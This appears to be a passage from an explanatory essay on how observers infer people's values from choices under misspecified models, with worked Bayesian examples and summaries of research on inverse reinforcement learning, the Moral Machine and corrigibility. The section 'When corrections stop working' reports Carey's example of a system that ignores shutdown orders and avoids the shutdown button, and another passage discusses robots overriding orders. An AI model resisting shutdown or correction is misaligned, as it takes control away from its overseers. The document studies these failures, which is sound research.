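Suppose Nadia always keeps her promises. In each of 100 cases, a larger group of strangers and a smaller group of relatives both want her help, and she has already promised it to one of them. Her neighbour records which group she helps but doesn't know about the promises. He gives a prior probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. One is that she is impartial and helps the larger group with probability 0.9, and the other is that she is partial to kin and helps the larger group with probability 0.2.

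Suppose her promises favour the larger group in 60 of the 100 cases. The log-likelihoods are:

$$\text{impartial:}\quad 60\ln 0.9 + 40\ln 0.1 = -6.3 - 92.1 = -98.4$$

$$\text{partial to kin:}\quad 60\ln 0.2 + 40\ln 0.8 = -96.6 - 8.9 = -105.5$$

The difference is 7.07, so the neighbour concludes at odds of about 1,170 to 1 ($e^{7.07}$) that Nadia is impartial. If she had happened to make three of those promises to her relatives instead, he would have concluded at odds of 40 to 1 that she is partial to kin.

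| Cases out of 100 in which she helps the larger group | Log-likelihood, impartial | Log-likelihood, partial to kin | Neighbour's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −120.4 | −91.6 | 3 trillion to 1 for partial |
| 57 | −105.0 | −101.3 | 40 to 1 for partial |
| 58 | −102.8 | −102.7 | 1.1 to 1 for partial |
| 59 | −100.6 | −104.1 | 33 to 1 for impartial |
| 60 | −98.4 | −105.5 | 1,170 to 1 for impartial |

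Nadia's principle is the same in every row, and only her promises differ. The neighbour is unsure in just one of the five rows. If each promise independently had a 60% chance of favouring the larger group, about 62% of neighbours who watched 100 cases would become at least 33 to 1 confident that she is impartial. About 30% would become at least 40 to 1 confident that she is partial. Only 7% would remain unsure, because they would see exactly 58 cases in which the promise favoured the larger group.

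Both hypotheses fit badly, but his confidence grows because one fits less badly and the difference adds up over the cases. When the true rate is 60%, the divergence is 0.311 for the impartial hypothesis and 0.382 for the partial one, a difference of 0.071 per case. The odds in favor of the impartial hypothesis are then only 2 to 1 after 10 cases, but 1,170 to 1 after 100 and about 1.4 million to 1 after 200.

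The odds favour the impartial hypothesis even though it predicts that she will help the larger group in 90 cases and she did so in only 60. This poor fit does not show in the odds because the only alternative, which predicts 20, fits even worse. The neighbour would notice the gap if he compared the impartial hypothesis with the record itself, but he can apply Bayes' rule without doing so.

Now suppose he learns which group she had promised to help in each case, and adds the hypothesis that she keeps her promises 95% of the time. All 100 choices match her promises, so the log-likelihood is:

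$$100\ln 0.95 = -5.1$$

The corresponding figure for the impartial hypothesis on the same 60 cases is −98.4, so the odds are about $3 \times 10^{40}$ to 1 in favour of promise-keeping. Even if he had initially thought promise-keeping a billion times less likely than impartiality, the odds would still be about $3 \times 10^{31}$ to 1. He was confident in the wrong answer only relative to the alternatives he had considered.

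### A missing principle and a missing feature

The neighbour reached the right answer by adding the principle that Nadia keeps promises and by starting to record a new feature, which group she had promised to help. An observer can lack either the principle or the feature without lacking the other, and each problem has a different remedy.

If he had recorded the promises but never considered that they might matter, he would be missing only the principle, and he could add it as a hypothesis and reanalyse the choices he already had. But if he never recorded the promises, adding the hypothesis would not help, because he could not calculate the probability it gives to any of her choices. A thousand more cases recorded in the same way would not help either.

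He might try to compensate with more flexible hypotheses about the features he does have, such as letting the probability of helping the larger group be any number from 0 to 1. His posterior would then narrow around 0.6, and he could predict how often Nadia will help the larger group as long as her promises keep the same pattern. In the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1, a rate of 0.6 means helping the larger group is better by 0.41 units. He would conclude that Nadia slightly prefers to help more people and chooses rather erratically, when in fact she is consistent and does not consider numbers. If next year she makes most of her promises to relatives, he will think her values have changed.

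Omitted-variable bias occurs when the weight estimated for a recorded feature includes the influence of an unrecorded feature correlated with it. Many morally relevant features are correlated. For example, someone's relatives are often also the people he has made promises to, owes favours to or lives closest to. An observer who records only kinship will attribute the influence of these other factors to kinship, and more data will make him more confident in the inflated weight.

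### The wrong choice rule

An observer can consider every relevant principle and feature and still infer the wrong principle if he misunderstands how values lead to choices. Even a wrong value for the noise parameter $\beta$ can cause this error. Suppose Nadia is impartial but chooses erratically, with $\beta$ at 0.2, and her neighbour assumes that $\beta$ is 3. He again considers two hypotheses: that she is impartial, and that she counts a relative's benefit three times as much.

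On each of three Saturdays, she can help either a relative, who would gain 1, or a stranger, who would gain 4. She helps the relative about 35% of the time, so suppose she does so on one of the three. At the neighbour's $\beta$, the probability of helping the relative on a given Saturday is about 0.0001 if she is impartial and 0.047 if she favours kin. Together, the three choices give odds of about 350 to 1 that she favours kin.

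This mistake happens because his hypotheses fix the size of her weights as well as their ratio. If he also considered equal weights that were 15 times smaller, they would exactly offset his error about $\beta$.

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove a general version of this point in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study an observer with unlimited data who infers a reward function from a policy by assuming that the agent follows a particular choice rule. The assumed rule is robust to an error if the observer still always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are strictly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and weakly equivalent if they agree about which policies are best. Under strict equivalence, the softmax rule is robust only to a wrong $\beta$. Under weak equivalence, it is also robust if the agent follows some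 other rule, provided she takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions most often. The assumption that the agent always chooses perfectly is not robust to any error.

Equivalence is an all-or-nothing test, so it cannot distinguish a small mistake from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance $d$ between reward functions. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. Let $f$ be the observer's assumed rule for turning rewards into behaviour and $g$ the agent's real one. The main condition for $f$ to be $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ is:

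$$\text{if } f(R_1) = g(R_2), \text{ then } d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $R_2$ is the agent's real reward function and $R_1$ is one that the observer could infer from her behaviour. The condition means his answer is never more than $\epsilon$ from the truth. The full definition also requires that his answer would be within $\epsilon$ of the truth if his rule were correct, that she never behaves in a way his rule makes impossible, and that his rule differs from the one she follows.

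Few errors pass this test:

| What the observer gets wrong | What Skalse and Abate prove |
|---|---|
| the noise parameter $\beta$ in the softmax rule | he still ranks all policies correctly |
| how often the agent takes each action, by any small amount | he has no guarantee of an error below 1, if his rule is continuous |
| how much the agent discounts later rewards, by any small amount | he has no guarantee of an error below 0.5 |
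| what the agent's actions lead to, by any small amount | he has no guarantee of an error below 0.5 |

An almost indifferent agent illustrates the result about action frequencies. If Nadia helps the relative 50.5% of the time, the softmax rule implies that she slightly prefers to help him, but at 49.5% it implies that she slightly prefers not to. A tiny error in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

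A small error about discounting can matter because its effect grows with the stakes. Suppose Nadia values a benefit tomorrow at 90% of the same benefit today, so she is indifferent between 90 units today and 100 tomorrow. An observer who thinks the figure is 91% expects her to prefer the later benefit by one unit. To explain her indifference, he has to invent a one-unit dislike of the later option. If the benefits were 90,000 and 100,000, the invented dislike would be worth 1,000 units and could outweigh everything she actually cares about. Skalse and Abate had presumed in an earlier paper that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result, but their later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

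These worst-case results concern what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward function, not how wrong he is likely to be. Most people are far from indifferent about most moral choices, so a small error in observed frequencies would usually matter little. Skalse and Abate suggest that a more probabilistic definition might be fruitful, and that the negative results might not hold for a restricted set of reward functions that includes the true one. Discounting plays no part in Nadia's choices on a single Saturday, but errors about consequences can. If she helps her cousin because she wrongly believes that the stranger already has a lift to hospital, an observer who does not know what she believes will think that she neglects strangers.

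### The wrong set of options

A choice is evidence about someone's values only when compared with what else she could have done. Suppose a charity collector stops Nadia when she has £5 on her. She can give it or give nothing, and she gives it. Her neighbour sees this, but believes that she had £50 in her purse and that the collector accepts no less than £5. He therefore thinks she made the smallest donation she could, when she actually gave all the money she had on her.

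Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The researchers tested different errors in four simulated grids, where a person's route depended on how much she cared about avoiding lava, reaching a goal and spending time. She picked the best route from her own options, and the robot inferred what she cared about by assuming she had a different set. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its conclusions instead of those it would have reached with the correct set. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. Each row below summarises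 24 pairs of option sets, and "best route" means the best in either set.

| Did the person have the best route? | The robot's assumed options | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | left out some of hers | too confident | 0.04 |
| yes | included all of hers and some extra | not confident enough | −0.04 |
| yes | left out some of hers and included some extra | too confident | −0.001 |
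| no | included all of hers and some extra | not confident enough | 0.23 |
| no | left out some of hers and included some extra | no clear tendency | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. As with Nadia's £5, the person had only bad options and chose the least bad. The robot did not know about the worse options she had rejected, and it wrongly assumed that she had better ones. Her choice therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot inferred that she wanted long routes through lava.

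An observer who knows exactly which options a person had can still be misled if the person's preferred option was not among them. The Moral Machine, for example, gives respondents no way to say that they want the self-driving car to ignore differences such as age and gender.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions about one characteristic at a time. About half had to choose which group the car should kill to save the other. The rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. Among those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. An observer who fitted the softmax rule, with $\beta$ set to 1, to the forced answers would infer that saving women is worth about two units more than saving men. The other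 group's answers suggest that nearly everyone would prefer the car to ignore gender, and that the preference for women may only break ties.

Because the equal option did not mention killing, the researchers ran a second study with 843 people. Its third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, to one that also considered personal characteristics.

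Edmond Awad and other researchers behind the Moral Machine published a reply alongside Bigman and Gray's article. They accept that their respondents had no explicit way to ask for equal treatment. But they argue that because the scenarios varied several characteristics at once, a respondent who thought age irrelevant could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, the estimated preference for the young would have disappeared. They also argue that the equal-treatment option was worded attractively, and could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that the more neutral wording in the second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

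Their best evidence comes from sliders that the website offered after the 13 scenarios. Users could show how much each characteristic should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position for gender and fitness was equality, and preferences on both had also been weak in the scenarios. Most users still favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones. The sliders and scenarios clearly differed only on social status, where people appeared to prefer saving high-status characters in the scenarios but mostly chose equality on the slider.

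The sliders are also an imperfect test. Each one started at an estimate based on the user's earlier answers, which may have influenced where the user left it, and only people who agreed to explain their decisions saw them. Under both methods, most people wanted a car to ignore gender, fitness and status. But about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants also chose equal treatment for age, while the slider users favoured the young. Forced choices between two groups cannot settle this disagreement, however many people answer, because they do not offer equal treatment as an option.

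### When corrections stop working

A wrong conclusion does more damage when someone acts on it, and the person it concerns may struggle to correct it. Suppose a program schedules Nadia's help using her neighbour's two hypotheses and his odds of 1,170 to 1 that she is impartial. It assigns her to the larger group, and she overrules it because she has promised to help her relatives. The program has no record of promises, so it can only count her correction as one more choice in favour of relatives.

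Each such correction counts 8 to 1 for the partial hypothesis. One correction brings the odds against that hypothesis down to about 147 to 1, and after four the program favours it. The program then starts sending her to her relatives when she has promised to help the strangers. Her corrections can only move it between the two wrong principles, never to the right one. If it had already seen 1,000 cases at the same rate of 60%, she would need 34 corrections in a row to make the odds even.

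Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how the same problem could lead a system to ignore an order to shut down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a system tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. Earlier work had suggested that such a system would accept correction because an order is evidence of what the person wants. If she tells it to stop, she probably knows that continuing would be bad.

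In Carey's example, the value of continuing depends on a number $\theta$ that only the person knows, and that is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| | Value of continuing if $\theta = 0$ | Value of continuing if $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The person's real reward, $2 - 52\theta$ | 2 | −50 |
| The system's reward after a programmer's sign error, $2 + 52\theta$ | 2 | 54 |

Shutting down is worth 0. Without the error, the system would treat an order to shut down as evidence that $\theta$ is 1 and would obey. With the error, continuing looks better than shutting down whichever value $\theta$ has, so the order can change the system's beliefs about $\theta$ but can't make it stop. Carey supposes that the error occurs 10% of the time, so in 5% of cases the system continues when $\theta$ is 1 and loses 50. These cases reduce the average result by 2.5, and since the person can never gain more than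 2, she does worse on average than she would without the system.

The earlier theorems assumed that the system's posterior was correct, in which case its departures from orders do no harm on average. Carey points out that a system with the wrong reward function or the wrong prior has an incorrect posterior, which will not converge to the truth. Uncertainty makes a system responsive to correction only if the system considers it possible that the correction is right. *Human Control*, a later paper, cites Carey's result and notes that these systems may also ignore instructions when the person is less rational.

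One response is to make the system shut down on command regardless of what it believes. In Carey's example, this raises the average result to 0.9, because the person can stop the faulty system before it does any damage. But if the system can choose a route that avoids the shutdown button, the faulty version takes it. These examples are deliberately simple, and the 10% error rate is an assumption, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it would be.

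### When a wrong model does no harm

No hypothesis about human choices is exactly right, so misspecification cannot always be disastrous. Nadia never breaks a promise, so the hypothesis that she keeps her promises 95% of the time is false, but it includes the right principle and predicts her choices almost perfectly. A wrong hypothesis is harmless if it gives the right answer to the observer's question. The neighbour who estimated that Nadia helps the larger group 60% of the time could plan for how many strangers will need another helper, as long as the pattern of her promises stays the same, but he could not explain her choices.

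A missing feature may also do little harm if it is unrelated to the features the observer records. Suppose Nadia's promises favour the larger group in exactly half the cases. A neighbour who allows any probability from 0 to 1 will find that she helps each group equally often, and will rightly conclude that she favours neither large groups nor relatives. His only mistake will be to think that she chooses at random. The neighbour with two fixed hypotheses, who saw the same choices, gave odds of 3 trillion to 1 that she favoured relatives. The first neighbour avoids this error because his hypotheses include one on which neither consideration matters.

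A wrong likelihood can still lead to the right parameter. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, study models whose true likelihood is too difficult to calculate, so researchers replace it with a normal distribution. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true parameter if the replacement has the correct mean and covariance for each parameter value, these differ between parameter values, and some technical conditions hold. But the posterior can be too narrow or too wide, so an observer could have too much or too little confidence in a correct estimate.

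Errors about options can also cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. A particular case can still go badly. Their results suggest that it is safer to assume too many options than too few, because a larger set is less likely to produce the disasters in the last row of their results. But assuming too many can also lead to regret. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that she had considered others too. The best route avoided the lava and did not end at the goal. The robot took her failure to choose it as evidence about what she wanted, and its regret was 0.67.

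## How can an observer discover that the true principle is missing?

After 100 cases, Nadia's neighbour put the odds that she was impartial at 1,170 to 1, although she was keeping promises he knew nothing about. Those odds only compared his two hypotheses with each other, so they would have been the same if both had made her choices a trillion times less probable. To discover that both are wrong, he has to compare their predictions with what she did.

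### Predictive checks

In a predictive check, an observer works out what choices his best hypothesis would normally produce and compares them with the choices he saw. If several hypotheses are still plausible, he averages their predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

The impartial hypothesis predicts that Nadia will help the larger group in about 90 cases out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3. She helped it in 60, which is ten standard deviations too few. If the hypothesis were true, a count that low would occur about three times in a thousand trillion. The partial hypothesis predicts 20 cases with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 is ten standard deviations too many. The neighbour should therefore reject both hypotheses.

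What he learns depends on what he compares. The more flexible hypothesis, on which Nadia helps the larger group at a fixed rate of 60%, matches the total perfectly. But if he has a record of her promises, he can also look at where the errors fall:

| Whom Nadia had promised to help | Cases | Predicted number in which she helps the larger group | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger group | 60 | 36 | 60 |
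| smaller group | 40 | 24 | 0 |

The errors cancel in the total, but each row is off by 24 cases. Random noise would rarely produce errors this large that divide so neatly by whether a promise was made. When errors vary with a feature that the hypothesis leaves out, that feature, or something correlated with it, probably matters.

If he has no record of Nadia's promises, he can still test whether her choices are as random as his hypothesis implies. Someone who randomly chose to help the larger group 60% of the time would make the same choice in two identical cases only 52% of the time. If the same two groups ask Nadia again while her promise still stands, she will make the same choice. Under his hypothesis, ten matching pairs in a row would have a probability of about 0.1%. He would then know that something he has not recorded affects her choices, but not what it is.

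Searching for patterns also produces false alarms. If the observer tests 20 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of looking important by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. He needs to test any feature he finds this way on new choices.

### Using a neural network as a reference

With enough data, researchers can estimate how predictable people's choices are before they have a good theory of them. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did this with 15,226,477 judgments from the Moral Machine about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained a neural network on the judgments and fitted a much simpler model to the same data. The network had over 3,000 parameters and could represent very complicated patterns, but nobody could identify moral principles by inspecting it. They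 used it as a reference, because where its predictions differed from the simple model's, the simple model had probably missed something predictable.

It might seem easier to look for the biggest gaps between the simple model and the data. Agrawal and colleagues explain why this can mislead:

$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

Here $y$ is the observed result for a dilemma, $g$ is the simple model's prediction, $f$ is the true value and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The gap between $y$ and $g$ combines the model's real error with noise, and among millions of different dilemmas, the largest gaps will mostly come from extreme noise. A network makes errors too, but they shrink as the data grow. Once they are small enough, the gap between the network and the simple model shows the simple model's real errors better than the observed gap does. The researchers assumed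 they had reached that point when the network began to predict better than the simple model.

The largest gap between their simple model and the data shows the danger of treating every gap as a sign of a missing principle. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The simple model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans. The researchers attributed the odd result to noise. Sampling error in 649 answers would be only a percentage point or two, so a fault in the data seems more likely, but neither explanation justifies adding a principle that favours pets.

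The simple model gave each of 20 kinds of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas where the car could either stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these, it predicted that 70% of respondents would choose an outcome that only 30% chose, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. The researchers therefore added a rule that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals, and kept looking for differences between the two sets of predictions.

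| Model | What it includes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Characters only | a value for each kind of character | 71.9% |
| Starting model | both of the above | 75.6% |
| After round 1 | rules for species, age, fitness, gender, status and number of lives | 76.0% |
| After round 2 | rules for pregnant women and doctors, and finer age groups | 76.4% |
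| After round 3 | pairs of these rules and circumstances in combination | 76.4% |
| After round 4 | combinations of three | 76.8% |
| Neural network | no built-in principles | 76.8% |
| Estimated maximum | the most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The total gain was only 1.2 percentage points, because the starting model already predicted most dilemmas well. The disagreements also led to more specific discoveries, which the researchers tested in preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants. Participants saved criminals over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over a dog. They also seemed to blame children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them, and 10 of the 12 comparisons matched the predictions. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally, but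 gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt. The new data make it unlikely that the search found these patterns by chance.

The method can only find features that are in the network's inputs. Agrawal and colleagues gave the network 42 numbers describing each dilemma, so the method could detect that some combination of them mattered. A network trained on the neighbour's records, with no information about promises, would do no better than his 60% hypothesis, and the matching accuracy would make the hypothesis look successful. The Moral Machine models also use one set of weights for everyone, so the remaining errors include disagreements between respondents. The estimated maximum is somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated it from the same answers being predicted.

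One person rarely makes enough choices for this. Ho and Griffiths describe a competition to predict choices between gambles, with 90 training problems, in which psychological models beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210, fairly generic machine learning won. An observer with little data might use a reference someone else has trained. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes a similar procedure with Centaur, a large model of human behaviour, as the reference. The researchers used Centaur's predictions to improve a simple model of choices between products with several attributes, until it predicted as well as Centaur.

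### Comparing 526 utility functions

An observer can also search a large class of hypotheses that he is able to interpret. Stanley and colleagues built 526 utility functions for their dictator games by switching 17 design features on or off, such as whether the function gives any weight to the partner's payoff. They fitted each function to the responses of 73 students, who took turns choosing and predicting and gave about 120 responses each. They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves with fit and worsens with each extra parameter. The best-ranked function has seven parameters:

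$$U = s\,(x-x')^{\gamma_1} + a\,(y-y')^{\gamma_2} - b\,\max(y-x,0)^{\gamma_3} - c\,\max(x-y,0)^{\gamma_3}$$

The chooser's payoff is $x$ and her partner's is $y$. In the other option, their payoffs are $x'$ and $y'$. The chooser gives weight $s$ to her own payoff, $a$ to her partner's payoff, $b$ to being behind and $c$ to being ahead. An exponent above 1 makes large differences count more than proportionally.

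| Parameter | Average among choosers | Average that predictors expected at the start |
|---|---|---|
| own payoff, $s$ | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| partner's payoff, $a$ | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| dislike of being behind, $b$ | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| dislike of being ahead, $c$ | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| exponent for own payoff, $\gamma_1$ | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| exponent for partner's payoff, $\gamma_2$ | 1.34 | 0.85 |
| exponent for inequality, $\gamma_3$ | 1.38 | 0.94 |

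Participants' own weights did not significantly predict the weights they expected in others, so they do not seem to have assumed that other people were like themselves.

About a third of choosers had a negative weight on their partner's payoff, and 11% had a negative weight on their own. Some of the apparent spite could be strategic, since players knew they might meet again. The average weight on the partner's payoff is not clearly different from zero, given how much it varied among 73 people. The estimate that choosers valued their own payoff nine times as much as a stranger's is an average of the ratios for only 30 participants. On average, they gave their own payoff 75.5% of the combined weight, about three times their partner's share, so a few people who cared very little about their partner must have pulled the average ratio up.

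Stanley and colleagues also show what can happen when a function leaves out a motive. Some well-known functions give no weight to the partner's payoff and explain generosity entirely as a dislike of inequality. Suppose a chooser cares half as much about her partner's payoff as about her own and does not care about inequality at all. Her real utility is $x + 0.5y$. If an observer fits a function without an altruism term, he can still represent her choices when she is ahead by setting $c$ to one third:

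$$x - \tfrac{1}{3}(x-y) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(x + 0.5y)$$

This is her real utility multiplied by a constant, which the noise parameter can offset. As long as she is ahead in every option, the observer will predict her choices perfectly and conclude that she dislikes inequality.

He can discover the mistake by offering choices in which she is behind. Suppose she can have 2 while her partner gets either 3 or 5. She prefers the second option, although it increases the gap, whereas someone who disliked being behind would prefer the first. Some earlier studies required the dislike of being behind to be at least as strong as the dislike of being ahead, so their functions would mispredict this choice and a predictive check could expose the error. But if the observer lets $b$ fall to minus one third, his function again fits all her choices, and he will conclude that she dislikes being ahead and enjoys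 being behind. No check on her choices can then correct him, because the two descriptions are equivalent, although they can differ in their predictions if utilities are curved.

Stanley and colleagues report that removing the altruism term worsened the score by about 442 points, when a difference of 10 usually counts as decisive. However, their scores probably favour complicated functions too much, because they fitted the parameters separately for each participant but counted each parameter only once in the penalty. With seven parameters for each of 73 people, they fitted at least 511 numbers. Even under the Akaike information criterion's milder penalty of two points for each of these, a function with four parameters or fewer would score better than the winning function. A different function, which values payoffs relative to the midpoint of 3, also described 37 of the 73 participants better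 than the winning function did.

In another experiment, Stanley and colleagues studied the hypothesis classes that ordinary observers use. They asked 83 people to watch four computer players and predict their choices. The players were utilitarian, selfish, competitive or masochistic. The researchers then scored models of how the participants made their predictions, with lower scores meaning a better fit. In the Bayesian model with continuous weights, an observer can place a player anywhere on separate scales for self-interest and altruism, whereas in the models with discrete types, every player belongs to one of a few categories.

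| Model of how participants predicted | Misfit (negative log-likelihood) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, continuous weights | 5,811 |
| Bayesian, best set of discrete types | about 8,470 |
| fixed expectations, no learning | 10,684 |
| latest choice only, no memory | 12,058 |
| random predictions | 13,272 |
| Bayesian, "good" and "evil" types | 14,640 |
| Bayesian, the players' actual types and frequencies | 17,381 |

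The researchers tried over 15,000 sets of types, including every set of three or four from a grid of 25 points. None came close to the continuous model, even when the researchers restricted that model to the same coarse grid. The participants therefore seem to have kept intermediate possibilities open instead of sorting players into a few kinds. The comparison covers only two weights and very simple players. An observer who considers intermediate possibilities is less likely to have to choose between two bad extremes, as Nadia's neighbour did, but he can still lack the right principle.

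### Corrections and orders that no hypothesis explains

A robot that works with people may need to notice a missing principle after a single correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot has no feature for distance from the table, it will interpret her push as evidence about something else, such as speed.

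Their solution is to infer the noise parameter $\beta$ together with the person's weights. If some set of weights explains her behaviour well, the robot infers a high $\beta$ for those weights. If none does, the best-fitting $\beta$ is low for every set of weights. The researchers fix the overall size of the weights, since otherwise larger weights could make up for a lower $\beta$.

Nadia's neighbour could do the same. At $\beta = 1$, his impartial hypothesis predicts that she helps the larger group 90% of the time. To match the observed 60%, he has to reduce $\beta$ to 0.18. The partial hypothesis fits best at $\beta = 0$, where it predicts 50%. With these values, the odds in favour of the impartial hypothesis fall from 1,170:1 to 7.5:1. More importantly, both values of $\beta$ are very low, which suggests that neither hypothesis is much use.

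Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot whose only features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a person guided its arm imperfectly towards the table, the robot still gave the correct weights the highest probability, with a moderately high $\beta$. When a simulated demonstration kept a cup away from a person's body, a distance the robot had no feature for, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of $\beta$.

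The robot can then stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the correction. Ignoring the correction prevents the robot from drawing a wrong conclusion, but the robot still doesn't do what the person wanted. For example, a scheduling program that ignored Nadia's corrections would keep sending her to the wrong group.

A low $\beta$ can also mean that the person is erratic. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite mistake, in which a robot explains a correction fairly well with the wrong features and treats the remaining error as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the hypothesis class grows. They propose collecting many varied corrections, because each may fit some hypothesis while no single hypothesis fits them all. They tested the method only on planning arm movements with a few features.

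Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of her is right, it can do better by inferring what she wants than by always obeying. Errors about features change this in opposite ways:

| Robot's features | Effect on obedience | Compared with always obeying |
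|---|---|---|
| some that matter to her are missing | obeys less than it should | can do worse |
| some irrelevant ones added | obeys more | still does better |

Milli and colleagues detect missing features from the robot's response to the first order. Their robot uses no prior and acts on the maximum-likelihood weights, which are those that make the order most probable. They prove that if any weights would make the order the best option, this robot will follow it, provided the limit on the size of the weights is large enough. If it would refuse, no weights on its features can explain the order, so it is probably missing a feature and should obey. This robot also takes the same actions when it has the wrong value for the person's noise, so that error does not make it wrongly detect a missing feature.

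Suppose a scheduling program records only how many people are in each group and how many of them are Nadia's relatives. It can send her to help a group of two people including one relative, three people including two relatives, or four people including three relatives. Nadia orders it to choose the middle group because she promised to help them. Whatever weights the program gives to people and relatives, the middle group's value is halfway between the other two, so it can never beat both. The program can infer from this one order that it is missing something. If only the other two groups were available, some set of weights could explain either choice, and the program could not detect the problem. Checking whether any weights explain an order is most useful when the program records few features and has many options.

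An order that no weights explain could also be a mistake, such as a slip of the tongue, and the robot would then be wrong to obey it. Obeying may still be a reasonable risk for a first order, when the robot has little other evidence about what the person wants.

### What each remedy costs

Including extra features makes each weight harder to estimate, although the results on obedience support it and a larger class gives an observer more chances to include the right principle. Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 choosers with known parameters, gave each 60 games and tried to recover the parameters from their choices. The average correlation between true and recovered values was 0.97 for the best function with one parameter, 0.63 for the best with seven and 0.44 for the best with nine.

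Even within the seven-parameter function, some estimates were much better than others. The correlation was 0.86 for the weight on the partner's payoff but only 0.60 for the dislike of being ahead, and below 0.4 for two of the exponents. An observer could therefore predict choices well and still know little about a particular person's exponents. Averages across people can be more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. In a further simulation, the average exponent for the partner's payoff showed almost no bias.

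The observer could add a catch-all hypothesis that stands for "something I haven't thought of" instead of listing more principles. He has to decide what probability it gives to each choice, which is difficult because he does not know what it contains. Suppose the neighbour gives it a prior of 1%, splits the rest equally between his two original hypotheses, and has the catch-all assign a probability of one half to every choice. After the 100 cases, the catch-all is about 90 billion times as probable as the impartial hypothesis, so he knows that he needs a better hypothesis.

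But this catch-all comes out ahead only when the other hypotheses predict her choices worse than a coin toss would. Suppose Nadia's promises had favoured the larger group in 80 cases instead of 60. Even with equal priors, the impartial hypothesis would then beat the catch-all by 2.8 million to 1, although she was still only keeping promises. A predictive check would be more sensitive, because an impartial Nadia would help the larger group 80 times or fewer in only about one of every 500 sets of 100 cases. The catch-all also doesn't help the neighbour predict what Nadia will do next.

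He could also make himself less confident by raising every likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{hypothesis}) \times P(\text{choices} \mid \text{hypothesis})^{\eta}$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, ten choices count as much as one did before, and his odds in favour of the impartial hypothesis fall from 1,170 to 1 to about 2 to 1. This protects him from acting too soon on a bad hypothesis, but it only delays the mistake. After 1,000 cases at the same rate, his odds would again be 1,170 to 1. A low $\eta$ also slows his learning when the right hypothesis is in his class, and the formula doesn't specify which value of $\eta$ to use.

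Asking Nadia could give him a principle he would never have thought of. The question has to be open, because if he asks only whether she cares more about relatives or about numbers, she has no way to mention promises. Questions take up her time, and a robot that asks too often may not be worth having. Her answer may also be wrong, since what people say they would do can differ greatly from what they do.

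He can treat her answer as a new hypothesis and test it. If she says she was keeping promises, he can write down her promises from now on and use them to predict her next 20 choices. If she keeps her promises 95% of the time, he should get about 19 right. If he instead predicts that she will choose the larger group every time, and her promises keep the same pattern, he should get about 12 right.

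## Why hold probabilities over moral theories instead of one set of weights?

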